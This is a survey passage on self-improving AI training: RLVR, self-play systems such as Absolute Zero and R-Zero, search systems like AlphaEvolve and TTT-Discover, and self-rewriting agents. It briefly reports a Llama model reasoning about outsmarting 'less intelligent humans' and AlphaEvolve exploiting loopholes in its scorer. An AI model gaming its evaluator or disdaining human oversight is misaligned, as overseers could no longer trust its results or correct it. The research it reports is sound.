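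The budget also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt, so pass@256 measures a model together with a checker. A user who cannot check answers gets the 2% success rate from the base model and the 80% rate from the trained model. RLVR therefore lets the model do in one attempt some of what previously took a model, a checker and 256 attempts. This matters most if it carries over to tasks that have no checker.

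Convincing evidence of a new ability would therefore be a trained model regularly solving fresh problems that the base model fails in k attempts, for a large, stated k. Lucky guesses would have to be unlikely to pass the check, and the model could not have been given solutions from a stronger model. *RL Grokking Recipe* comes closest, and its success depended on tests that gave partial credit. The experiments suggest that RLVR can extend what a small model can do when the reward lets it progress from easier successes to harder ones, and that ordinary RLVR on standard mathematics problems mostly does not. In either case, the novelty is relative to the model, because someone already knew the answers to the competition problems and had written the tests for the programs.

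## Experiments on models that set their own problems

In the experiments with automatic checks, people chose the problems, and a model learned nothing from those it always or never solved. A model that set its own problems might keep them at a useful difficulty as it improved. This idea comes from self-play, in which programs learned board games by playing against themselves.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

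DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings. As Google DeepMind (2017) explains, this network received only the stones on the board as input. It gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win, while AlphaGo had needed separate networks for these two jobs.

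Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched possible continuations, using its network's move probabilities to choose which moves to explore and its estimates of the winner to judge the resulting positions. Suppose the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search follows A for several moves and keeps reaching positions that the network rates as lost, so it spends more time on B and ends with 75% for B. The program uses these new figures to choose its move. Training then shifts the network towards them, so that it favours B in similar positions before any search. Later searches start from these better probabilities and usually find even better moves.

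The search adds computation, but it relies on the network's estimates and can repeat a systematic mistake in them. The results of the games correct such mistakes because the rules of Go, not the network, determine who wins. If the network overrates a type of position, games that pass through it will end in more losses than the network predicted, and training will lower the estimate.

According to Google DeepMind, each round of self-play improved AlphaGo Zero slightly, and better games led to better networks. The program eventually won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

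*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It beat the strongest existing program in each game. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. The same training method worked for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one of them cannot play another well.

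Several features of Go help a program that learns by playing itself. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so the result of every game is certain and takes almost no computation to check. Because the program is its own opponent, the opponent always matches its strength and improves at the same rate. Even random moves lead to a finished game with a winner, so the program can start learning without any prior skill.

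Most tasks people care about lack all of this. No rule determines which of two business plans is better, and writing better plans does not automatically produce a harder planning problem. Random words almost never form a plan. Self-play for language models therefore requires finding a judge, a source of suitable problems and a starting point.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, as the judge. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model plays two roles. As the proposer it sets problems, and as the solver it attempts them. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3] the output is 12. Hiding one of the three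 parts gives three types of task:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- Induction: given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The solver sees only half of the pairs, and its program has to work on the other half too, so it can't just list the cases it has seen.

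In abduction, the solver works backwards from a calculation's output to an input. This may take lengthy trial and error, even though the interpreter can compute the output from the input in a fraction of a second.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer gets a few earlier problems and has to write a program and an input that differ from them. The interpreter then runs the program. The system rejects the program if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes part of the problem. The interpreter also checks the solver's answers, so the model never grades its own answers.

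The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.5 for a problem solved four times and 0.875 for one solved once. It receives nothing for problems that the solver always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the solver barely manages. Aiming for such problems is risky for the proposer, because one more failure would reduce the reward from 0.875 to zero.

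The researchers started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Before any training, the base model used this example to write an initial set of problems. The researchers then trained six models, five of which appear in the table below, and tested them on standard code and mathematics benchmarks that the models had not practised on.

| Starting model | Code, before | Code, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
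|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The trained Coder-7B model averaged 50.4% correct answers across the two fields, 1.8 percentage points more than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. In mathematics alone, several models that had practised on human-written mathematics problems did better, averaging up to 45.8%.

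The gains in mathematics are surprising because the model had practised only on programs. Other models trained by reinforcement learning on human-collected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because most of those models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. But the two that started from the same Coder-7B model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner still gained much less than it did, about 4 points compared with 15.

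Some of the improvement probably comes from drawing out abilities the base model already had. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model averages 46.7 over both fields, almost the same as the 46.8 Qwen2.5-7B reached through self-play. The researchers also scored only one answer per problem, so their results can't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable. Distinguishing the two would require comparing pass@k at large k.

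Training the proposer to set better problems contributed less than the variety that Zhao and colleagues had built into the system by hand. Full training raised the general 7B model's average from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver still raised it to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's instructions lowered the final score to 43.8, and so did removing induction problems.

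### How much human data "zero data" contains

"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means nobody supplied problems or solutions for this stage of training. Developers had already pretrained the Qwen and Llama models on enormous amounts of human text, including code. Unlike AlphaZero, which could start from a random network, the Absolute Zero Reasoner needed a model that could already write working programs.

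The results also depended heavily on what the base model had learned. The same procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 3.2 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by 10.2. The Coder model began below the general Qwen model in mathematics and finished above it, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that programming skill helps the method work.

People also wrote the interpreter and the instructions, and chose the three types of task. The Llama model sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and the researchers concluded that such systems still need oversight.

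The experiment does show that a model can turn knowledge from human text into more reliable skill without further human examples, provided something independent of the model runs its programs. Other researchers have extended the approach to tasks less like programming. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that interpret images, and adds a role that writes code to draw the images for the questions. *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that use a search engine, and reports that earlier systems of this kind often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools.

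### Agreement in place of an interpreter

R-Zero, a system from 2025, does without the interpreter. Its two roles, called challenger and solver, are separate copies of a base model that train in turn. As Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe it, the solver answers each new question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the official one. If s is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

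min(s, 1 − s),

less a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest at s = 0.5. The solver then trains on the new questions and earns a reward whenever it gives the official answer.

Suppose that in ten attempts at 17 × 24 the solver writes 408, the correct answer, five times, 398 three times and something else twice. The challenger earns the highest possible reward, and training pushes the solver towards 408. If 398 had come up five times instead, the rewards would be the same and training would push the solver towards 398. This is a closed loop, because the model produces both the questions and the judgements. It relies on a majority vote, which reinforces common mistakes, as the theory section explained. The challenger's reward makes this worse by favouring questions on which only about half the attempts agree, where the most common answer is more likely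 to be wrong.

R-Zero nevertheless raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, while the Absolute Zero Reasoner raised it to 46.4. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero raised the average from 49.2 to 54.7, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner raised it to 52.7. R-Zero trained the models on mathematical questions and the Absolute Zero Reasoner trained them on programs, so the results do not show that judging answers by agreement works better than checking them with an interpreter. They do show that a closed loop can help for a while, but R-Zero's gains typically stopped after about three iterations, and further training took the model back towards its original performance.

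### New wording, old skill

Li and colleagues trace the stall to the challenger's questions. For example, one question might describe a farm where rabbits and chickens have 10 heads and 28 legs between them. If x is the number of rabbits, then 4x + 2(10 − x) = 28, so there are four rabbits. Another question might describe a car park that holds 10 cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels between them. The equation and the answer are the same, so a solver that can do one learns almost nothing from the other.

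R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions within a single batch, so the challenger can avoid it by changing a question's story or by returning to a topic from an earlier iteration. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training, which would suggest more varied questions, but the questions increasingly repeated the same underlying skills, both within and between iterations.

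Their system, R-Diverse, compares methods of solution instead. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short program with generic names such as x and y, so the questions about rabbits and cars become almost the same program. Another model converts the programs into lists of numbers so that the system can measure how similar they are. The system penalizes the challenger for questions close to any earlier one and for questions in areas it has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills.

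With these changes, Qwen3-4B rose from 50.7 after three iterations to 52.6 after five, and Qwen3-8B rose from 55.4 to 56.5. Reducing repetition prolonged the gains, so repetition does seem to be one cause of the stall. But five iterations are a short run, since each has only 5 training steps for the challenger and 15 for the solver. R-Diverse also relies on two outside models to recognise a repeated skill, and its official answers still come from a majority vote.

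### When a round adds nothing to learn

Repetition matters because what counts in a new round of training is what it adds to the previous one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, call this amount the learnable information gain. They measure it by training a small language model on the questions and answers of one round, then testing how well it predicts those of the next. The gain is

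average loss on the new round − average loss on the old round.

Suppose one round contains a thousand problems such as "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. How many pens are there?" The small model learns to predict this kind of text with an average loss of 2.00 bits per token. The second round adds a thousand problems about eggs in cartons and chairs in rows. The wording is new and the amount of data doubles, but the problems follow the same pattern, so the loss on them is 2.02 bits, a gain of only 0.02. A solver that can already multiply would learn nothing from them. If the second round instead asked how many pens are left over when 100 pens go into boxes of 8, the loss might rise to 2.30 bits, because both the question and the solution steps are new.

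When the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain has an exact form. Write P for the distribution of the old round's text and P′ for that of the new round. Then

gain = D(P′‖P) + H(P′) − H(P).

D is the divergence and H is the entropy from the theory section. If the two rounds have the same distribution, the gain is zero no matter how many problems the new round contains.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero with Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds to see what happens over a long run. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4. At several points in the run, they tested the model on the same 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

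| Round | Success on one attempt | Success within eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This decline is worse than the one in experiments with a reliable checker, where success within many attempts often fell but success on the first attempt usually rose. Here both fell, as one would expect if the solver was becoming more consistent in giving wrong answers. The trend is more informative than the scores, since elsewhere the same paper reports a score of 79% for R-Zero on a benchmark from the same collection of problems.

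R-Zero was not unusual. Wang and colleagues tracked six methods for 15 rounds, and accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined for all of them. The gain per round always fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of gains that low would have raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. That is less than a percentage point below the accuracy that the best stopping point would have given.

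The measure is a useful warning signal, but its name overstates what it measures. A round of random letters would score a high gain because it would be very hard to predict, even though it would contain nothing to learn. The measure also depends on wording, so the car-park problem might score as new with a small model trained only on text about farms. The measure can help show when to stop a loop, but it can't keep the loop going. To do that, the researchers added problems from outside data that resembled the model's failures and differed from what it had already practised. These raised its average on the seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6 to 55.7.

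### Three proposed remedies

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), at King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute, give a similar diagnosis with a stricter definition in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They measure learnable information by epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Random letters have almost none. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if the epiplexity of its data keeps rising, and they propose three ways to achieve this.

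One proposal is to improve the proposer and verifier along with the solver. Setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train itself to solve problems somewhat beyond its present level. But this advantage disappears if only the solver improves. The group suggests using the stronger solver's work to write better problems, for example by starting from a good program and working out a task it would solve.

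Another approach is to let the model's capacity grow, through more parameters or more time to reason. A model of fixed size eventually cannot learn from richer material, and a fixed limit on answer length makes it fail long problems it could otherwise have solved.

The last is to look for outside information. The proposer could identify the solver's mistakes, search for relevant documents and write problems that require them. The group thinks a loop without such a source is limited by what the model's weights already contain. As the theory section showed, that limit is firm for facts about the world but looser for mathematics and programming.

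The group has not built a system with these three features. Its experiments were meant to support the diagnosis. In one, the researchers ran nine iterations of the Absolute Zero procedure with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver's reward on abduction tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The epiplexity of the problems rose from 49,000 bits to 183,000, then fell back to 49,000. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that the problems are getting richer. Liu and colleagues also note that the proposer in such loops tends towards trivial programs, like the seed program that returns its input unchanged.

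There are reasons to be cautious about the epiplexity figures. On induction tasks, every reading was close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, whereas real changes in the problems would probably be more gradual. The method trains a model on the data several times and takes its reading at the pass that gives the shortest overall description, so the jumps could come from a change in which pass is selected. The group itself warns that the measure is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure need not be useful for any particular task.

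### Which problems to let in

Faulty problems can ruin a training loop even when the proposer keeps producing new ones. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of bad problems from those of bad rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict what a Python program prints. In some runs, a gate admitted a problem to the training pool only if its program ran without error and printed the same thing twice. In others, almost anything the proposer wrote went into the pool. They also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. They rewarded the proposer more when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

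They repeated all this with a tiny artificial language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
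| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination of rewards worked with the gate on, and rewarding agreement did nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. All of the combinations failed in Python when the gate was off. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer 16 times, right or wrong. This earned the full reward, so nothing in the reward pushed the solver to change. Bad problems made this easier without lowering the reward, so the reward could not filter them out.

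When the reward depended on the true output, training failed for a different reason. The pool filled with programs that had no single true output, such as one that prints the members of a set in an order that varies between runs. Such programs cannot exist in the artificial language, where solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting level without a gate. Pu and colleagues' claim that the gate matters more than the reward therefore holds for settings like Python, where a problem can look valid but have no definite answer, as is the case for most questions in ordinary language.

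When there was no gate and the solver was rewarded for agreement, a proposer with access to the truth caused the collapse sooner than one that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer with access to the truth wrote cleaner problems, so the solver's answers converged more easily, including on wrong ones.

The gate had to be strict. The researchers let it admit a share of the programs that had failed the test, using agreement as the solver's reward. With a 5% leak, accuracy on fresh problems stayed at 67%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% with a 20% leak but only 0.4% with a 40% leak, so a developer watching only the test scores would have had little warning. The damage can also come late. When the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%, the model matched the strict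 run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy had fallen to 42%, compared with 67% for the strict run.

This gate is a modest form of outside correction. In the runs with the agreement reward, it ensured that each question had a right answer but didn't give the solver that answer. The solver still reached 67%, which suggests that it could already work out most of the answers some of the time and that the agreement reward made it reliable.

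Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stopped. It was fast for about 160 steps, while the proposer still contributed new problems, then slower as the solver practised on old ones, until it ended at about step 440. By then, less than 1% of what the proposer wrote entered the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, because there were too few new problems at the right level. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding fresh problems from outside.

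### How open-ended the loops were

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system must keep producing output that is both novel and learnable for an observer. Wang and colleagues' measurements come close to testing novelty. Their observer is the small language model, and by the third round R-Zero's problems and answers were no harder for it to predict than those of the round before. The test is lenient because this observer retains only one round. A loop that alternated between two old topics would count as new every time, and Li and colleagues found that R-Zero does return to old material.

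All the loops stopped improving, except where the runs were too short to tell. R-Zero improved for three or four rounds. R-Diverse was still improving after five, but every method eventually declined in the longer runs. The gated Python loop lasted about 440 steps. After 200 steps, the two larger Coder models in the Absolute Zero experiment were still improving on tasks like those they practised, so their limit is unknown. All the gains were on short programs and on benchmark questions with definite answers.

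Larger models might go further. No model in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters, and in the Absolute Zero experiment the gain grew from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A stronger model could also generate more kinds of problem before it ran out, but the design of these loops doesn't force it to. When a Go program trains against itself, any improvement also gives it a stronger opponent, which poses new problems. When a solver gets better at predicting the output of programs, the proposer has to invent harder programs, but it can earn its reward by making an old one longer.

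## Systems that search for better solutions and reuse their best results

Self-play loops tend to run short of new problems. Another way to use a model's outputs is to give the model one hard problem that people care about and keep building on its best attempts. The model proposes a solution, a program called an evaluator scores it, and the system stores the best solutions and includes some of them when it prompts the model for more.

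For example, suppose someone draws two numbers independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and adds them. The problem is to choose a distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. If the numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, the peak is 2. A distribution with more weight near one end lowers it to π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the minimum. They later lowered the peak to about 1.51 and proved that it cannot go below 1.28.

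A model can write a program that outputs a distribution, and the evaluator can compute the distribution's peak. A peak of 1.505 is a new record, and the evaluator can confirm this even though nobody knows the true minimum. In the reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, someone already knew the answers.

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied this procedure to open problems in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that FunSearch looked for programs that generate mathematical objects instead of adjusting the objects directly. Many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, so a search among programs favours simple, regular solutions. It found new solutions to the cap set problem (how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line) and better rules for packing items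 into bins. But it could only evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of model outputs.

### Better prompts or a better model

FunSearch never changed its language model. It stored its best programs and put them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, so later attempts started from better programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a student who can never internalise the ideas behind an assignment.

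Other systems also update the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Strictly speaking, only these systems are trained on AI-generated data. Systems that reuse results only in the prompt are still relevant to the dispute, because they test whether a model and a checker can go beyond what people already knew. Their best results could also become training data for a later model.

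### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, leaves its models' weights fixed. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem and a simple starting program, along with a way of scoring the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, describes using the fast Gemini Flash for a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for deeper ones.
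3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database.

AlphaEvolve also rewards variety so that its database doesn't fill with near-copies of the current best program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. One lets several populations of programs develop separately, and the other keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

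AlphaEvolve can work on files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of model outputs. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues had it write programs that search for a solution instead of stating one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so a single call to the language model could lead to millions of low-compute trials. Beating the published record on the problem of the flattest sum cost a few dollars in model calls.

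### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, because the product has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller matrices and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers.

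Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a minimal code skeleton. Over 15 successive changes, the language models designed much of a numerical optimiser, which then found the 48 products. A computer can easily verify the result by expanding the products algebraically and confirming that they give the right answer for all matrices.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the result had much practical value. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications. Other researchers soon removed this limitation. A University of Lille catalogue lists a variant by Dumas and others that also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex coefficients. Davis's other reservation, about large matrices, still holds.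 Applied repeatedly to large n×n matrices, the new method takes a number of steps proportional to about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. The best methods known in theory need about n^2.37 but are too cumbersome to use.

The record of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices may not last. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem and reports that few people believe 48 is the minimum. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

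### Fifty problems, then sixty-seven

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The matches are hard to interpret, because the known solution may already be the best possible, or the language model's pretraining data may have included it.

The improvements varied in importance. One concerned the kissing number, the most spheres that can touch another of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known result from 592 to 593. Davis notes that the proven upper limit is 868, and he suspects that the two papers that reached 592 by more general methods will be more useful to mathematicians. He also complains that Google DeepMind did not name the problems on which AlphaEvolve found no improvement, or say how much human work and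 computing the successes took.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, answered part of this complaint by reporting AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, failures included. It matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. They found that it was good at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", where the difficulty was finding the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

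One example is the search for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. In a finite four-dimensional space, AlphaEvolve produced a construction that matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space and resembled it there too. The researchers had not supplied the publication, although the models might have seen it in pretraining. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

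AlphaEvolve's results in these experiments also depended heavily on the people using it. In one task, it had to remove as many points as possible from a plane with q² points while preserving a certain property. Without hints, the number of points it removed grew roughly like q log q. When the researchers told it that q^1.5 was possible, it quickly found constructions that achieved this rate. Experts on a problem always got much better results from the system than non-experts did.

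AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the scoring instead of solutions. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, a program can raise its score by letting the function dip below zero between those points. A search that selects the highest scores will select such programs as readily as real improvements.

Other groups have since matched or improved some of the records. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that equaled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. On the flattest-sum problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the peak to 1.5053 and later to 1.50317. ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's solution and reached 1.50314.

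### Inside Google

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. According to Google DeepMind, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix operation used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, those models helped speed up the training of their successors slightly.

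Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, says the system has become a regular tool in designing Google's AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to a note added to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

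Davis wrote in June 2025 that there was no evidence AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. The 2026 update lists such uses, including a 30% reduction in errors when detecting genetic variants. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that Davis was too pessimistic. In the genetics case, though, AlphaEvolve improved software scientists already used and did not propose a biological hypothesis.

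### Training during the search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model on the single problem it is trying to solve. It starts with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and trains it by reinforcement learning. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, most of them starting from stored solutions, and training then updates its weights. A run costs about $500.

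Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but for a discovery only the best attempt counts. The researchers therefore maximise

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. In training, an attempt with reward R has the advantage

e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1,

less a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose three attempts score 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average reward would give the middle attempt an advantage of +0.33 and make it more likely. With β = 2, the advantages are −0.99, −0.64 and +1.64, so training favours only the best attempt. The researchers adjust β during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too little signal later.

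The system also has to decide which stored solutions to build on. It rates each one by the best result built from it so far and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

The table below compares the system with the best human result, the best earlier AI result, and the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Task | Better is | Best human | Best earlier AI | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
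|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Flattest sum | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| A related inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
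| Removing noise from cell data | higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set records on most of the tasks, but training was not always necessary. On the overlap problem, independent attempts had already beaten AlphaEvolve's record. On the cell data, an open version of AlphaEvolve that used the same model without training scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover. TTT-Discover did not improve on the related inequality, only matched the known results for packing circles into a square, and did not beat the best human entry on another chip-programming task.

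For the graphics-chip program in the table, the researchers also measured what training and reuse each contributed. These are the running times in microseconds of the best programs found:

| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing and reuse alone cut the time by more than half, but only the two together beat the best human program. The comparison covers one task, and the researchers say further tuning might have helped the weaker versions. Still, it is direct evidence that training a model on its own attempts can improve the results of search, at least when the attempts build on each other.

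This kind of training aims to find one solution rather than build general ability, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else. The method also needs scores that can improve gradually, so it cannot yet work on problems where an attempt either succeeds or fails, as with most proofs.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems search for a better version of themselves. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Because such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

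The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, it chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

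Over a run, scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included more precise tools for editing files and a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best. When the original agent made all the changes instead, gains soon levelled off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents.

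The score may overstate the ability of agents selected on the same tasks. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. But the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

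The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model's weights fixed, along with the benchmarks and the rules for choosing agents from the archive. Because the weights did not change, the system is not, strictly speaking, trained on AI-generated data. Some related systems allow more to change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also allow changes to the procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole lineages of agents.

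*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied self-improvement to legal work, where answers are harder to check. The system can change only its written instructions, its notes on past attempts and its "skills", which are reusable guides to particular kinds of work. The model's weights and the software around it stay fixed. The system worked on 250 research tasks for a fictional law firm with 9,288 files, and each task had a list of criteria for a good answer. It learned from 150 of the tasks and was tested on the other 100.

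The share of test tasks on which an answer met every criterion rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. In one case, the model had searched for a "no-shop" clause, which bars a seller from seeking other buyers, and missed contracts that used a different heading. After learning, it searched for the alternative names from the start and judged the clauses by what they prohibited.

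The average share of criteria met rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.1% with the DeepSeek model and from 83.2% to 84.4% with the Qwen model. Another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, did the grading, and the researchers revised 46 criteria that they considered faulty. An earlier version of the DeepSeek system did better than the reported version on the training tasks but scored only 48% on the test tasks.

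Recursa also wrote practice tasks for itself from the firm's files before it saw the training tasks. This made its work more efficient, but the share of fully correct test answers rose only from 30% to 33% with the DeepSeek model and fell from 35% to 34% with the Qwen model. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's tasks and feedback.

### New results and given goals

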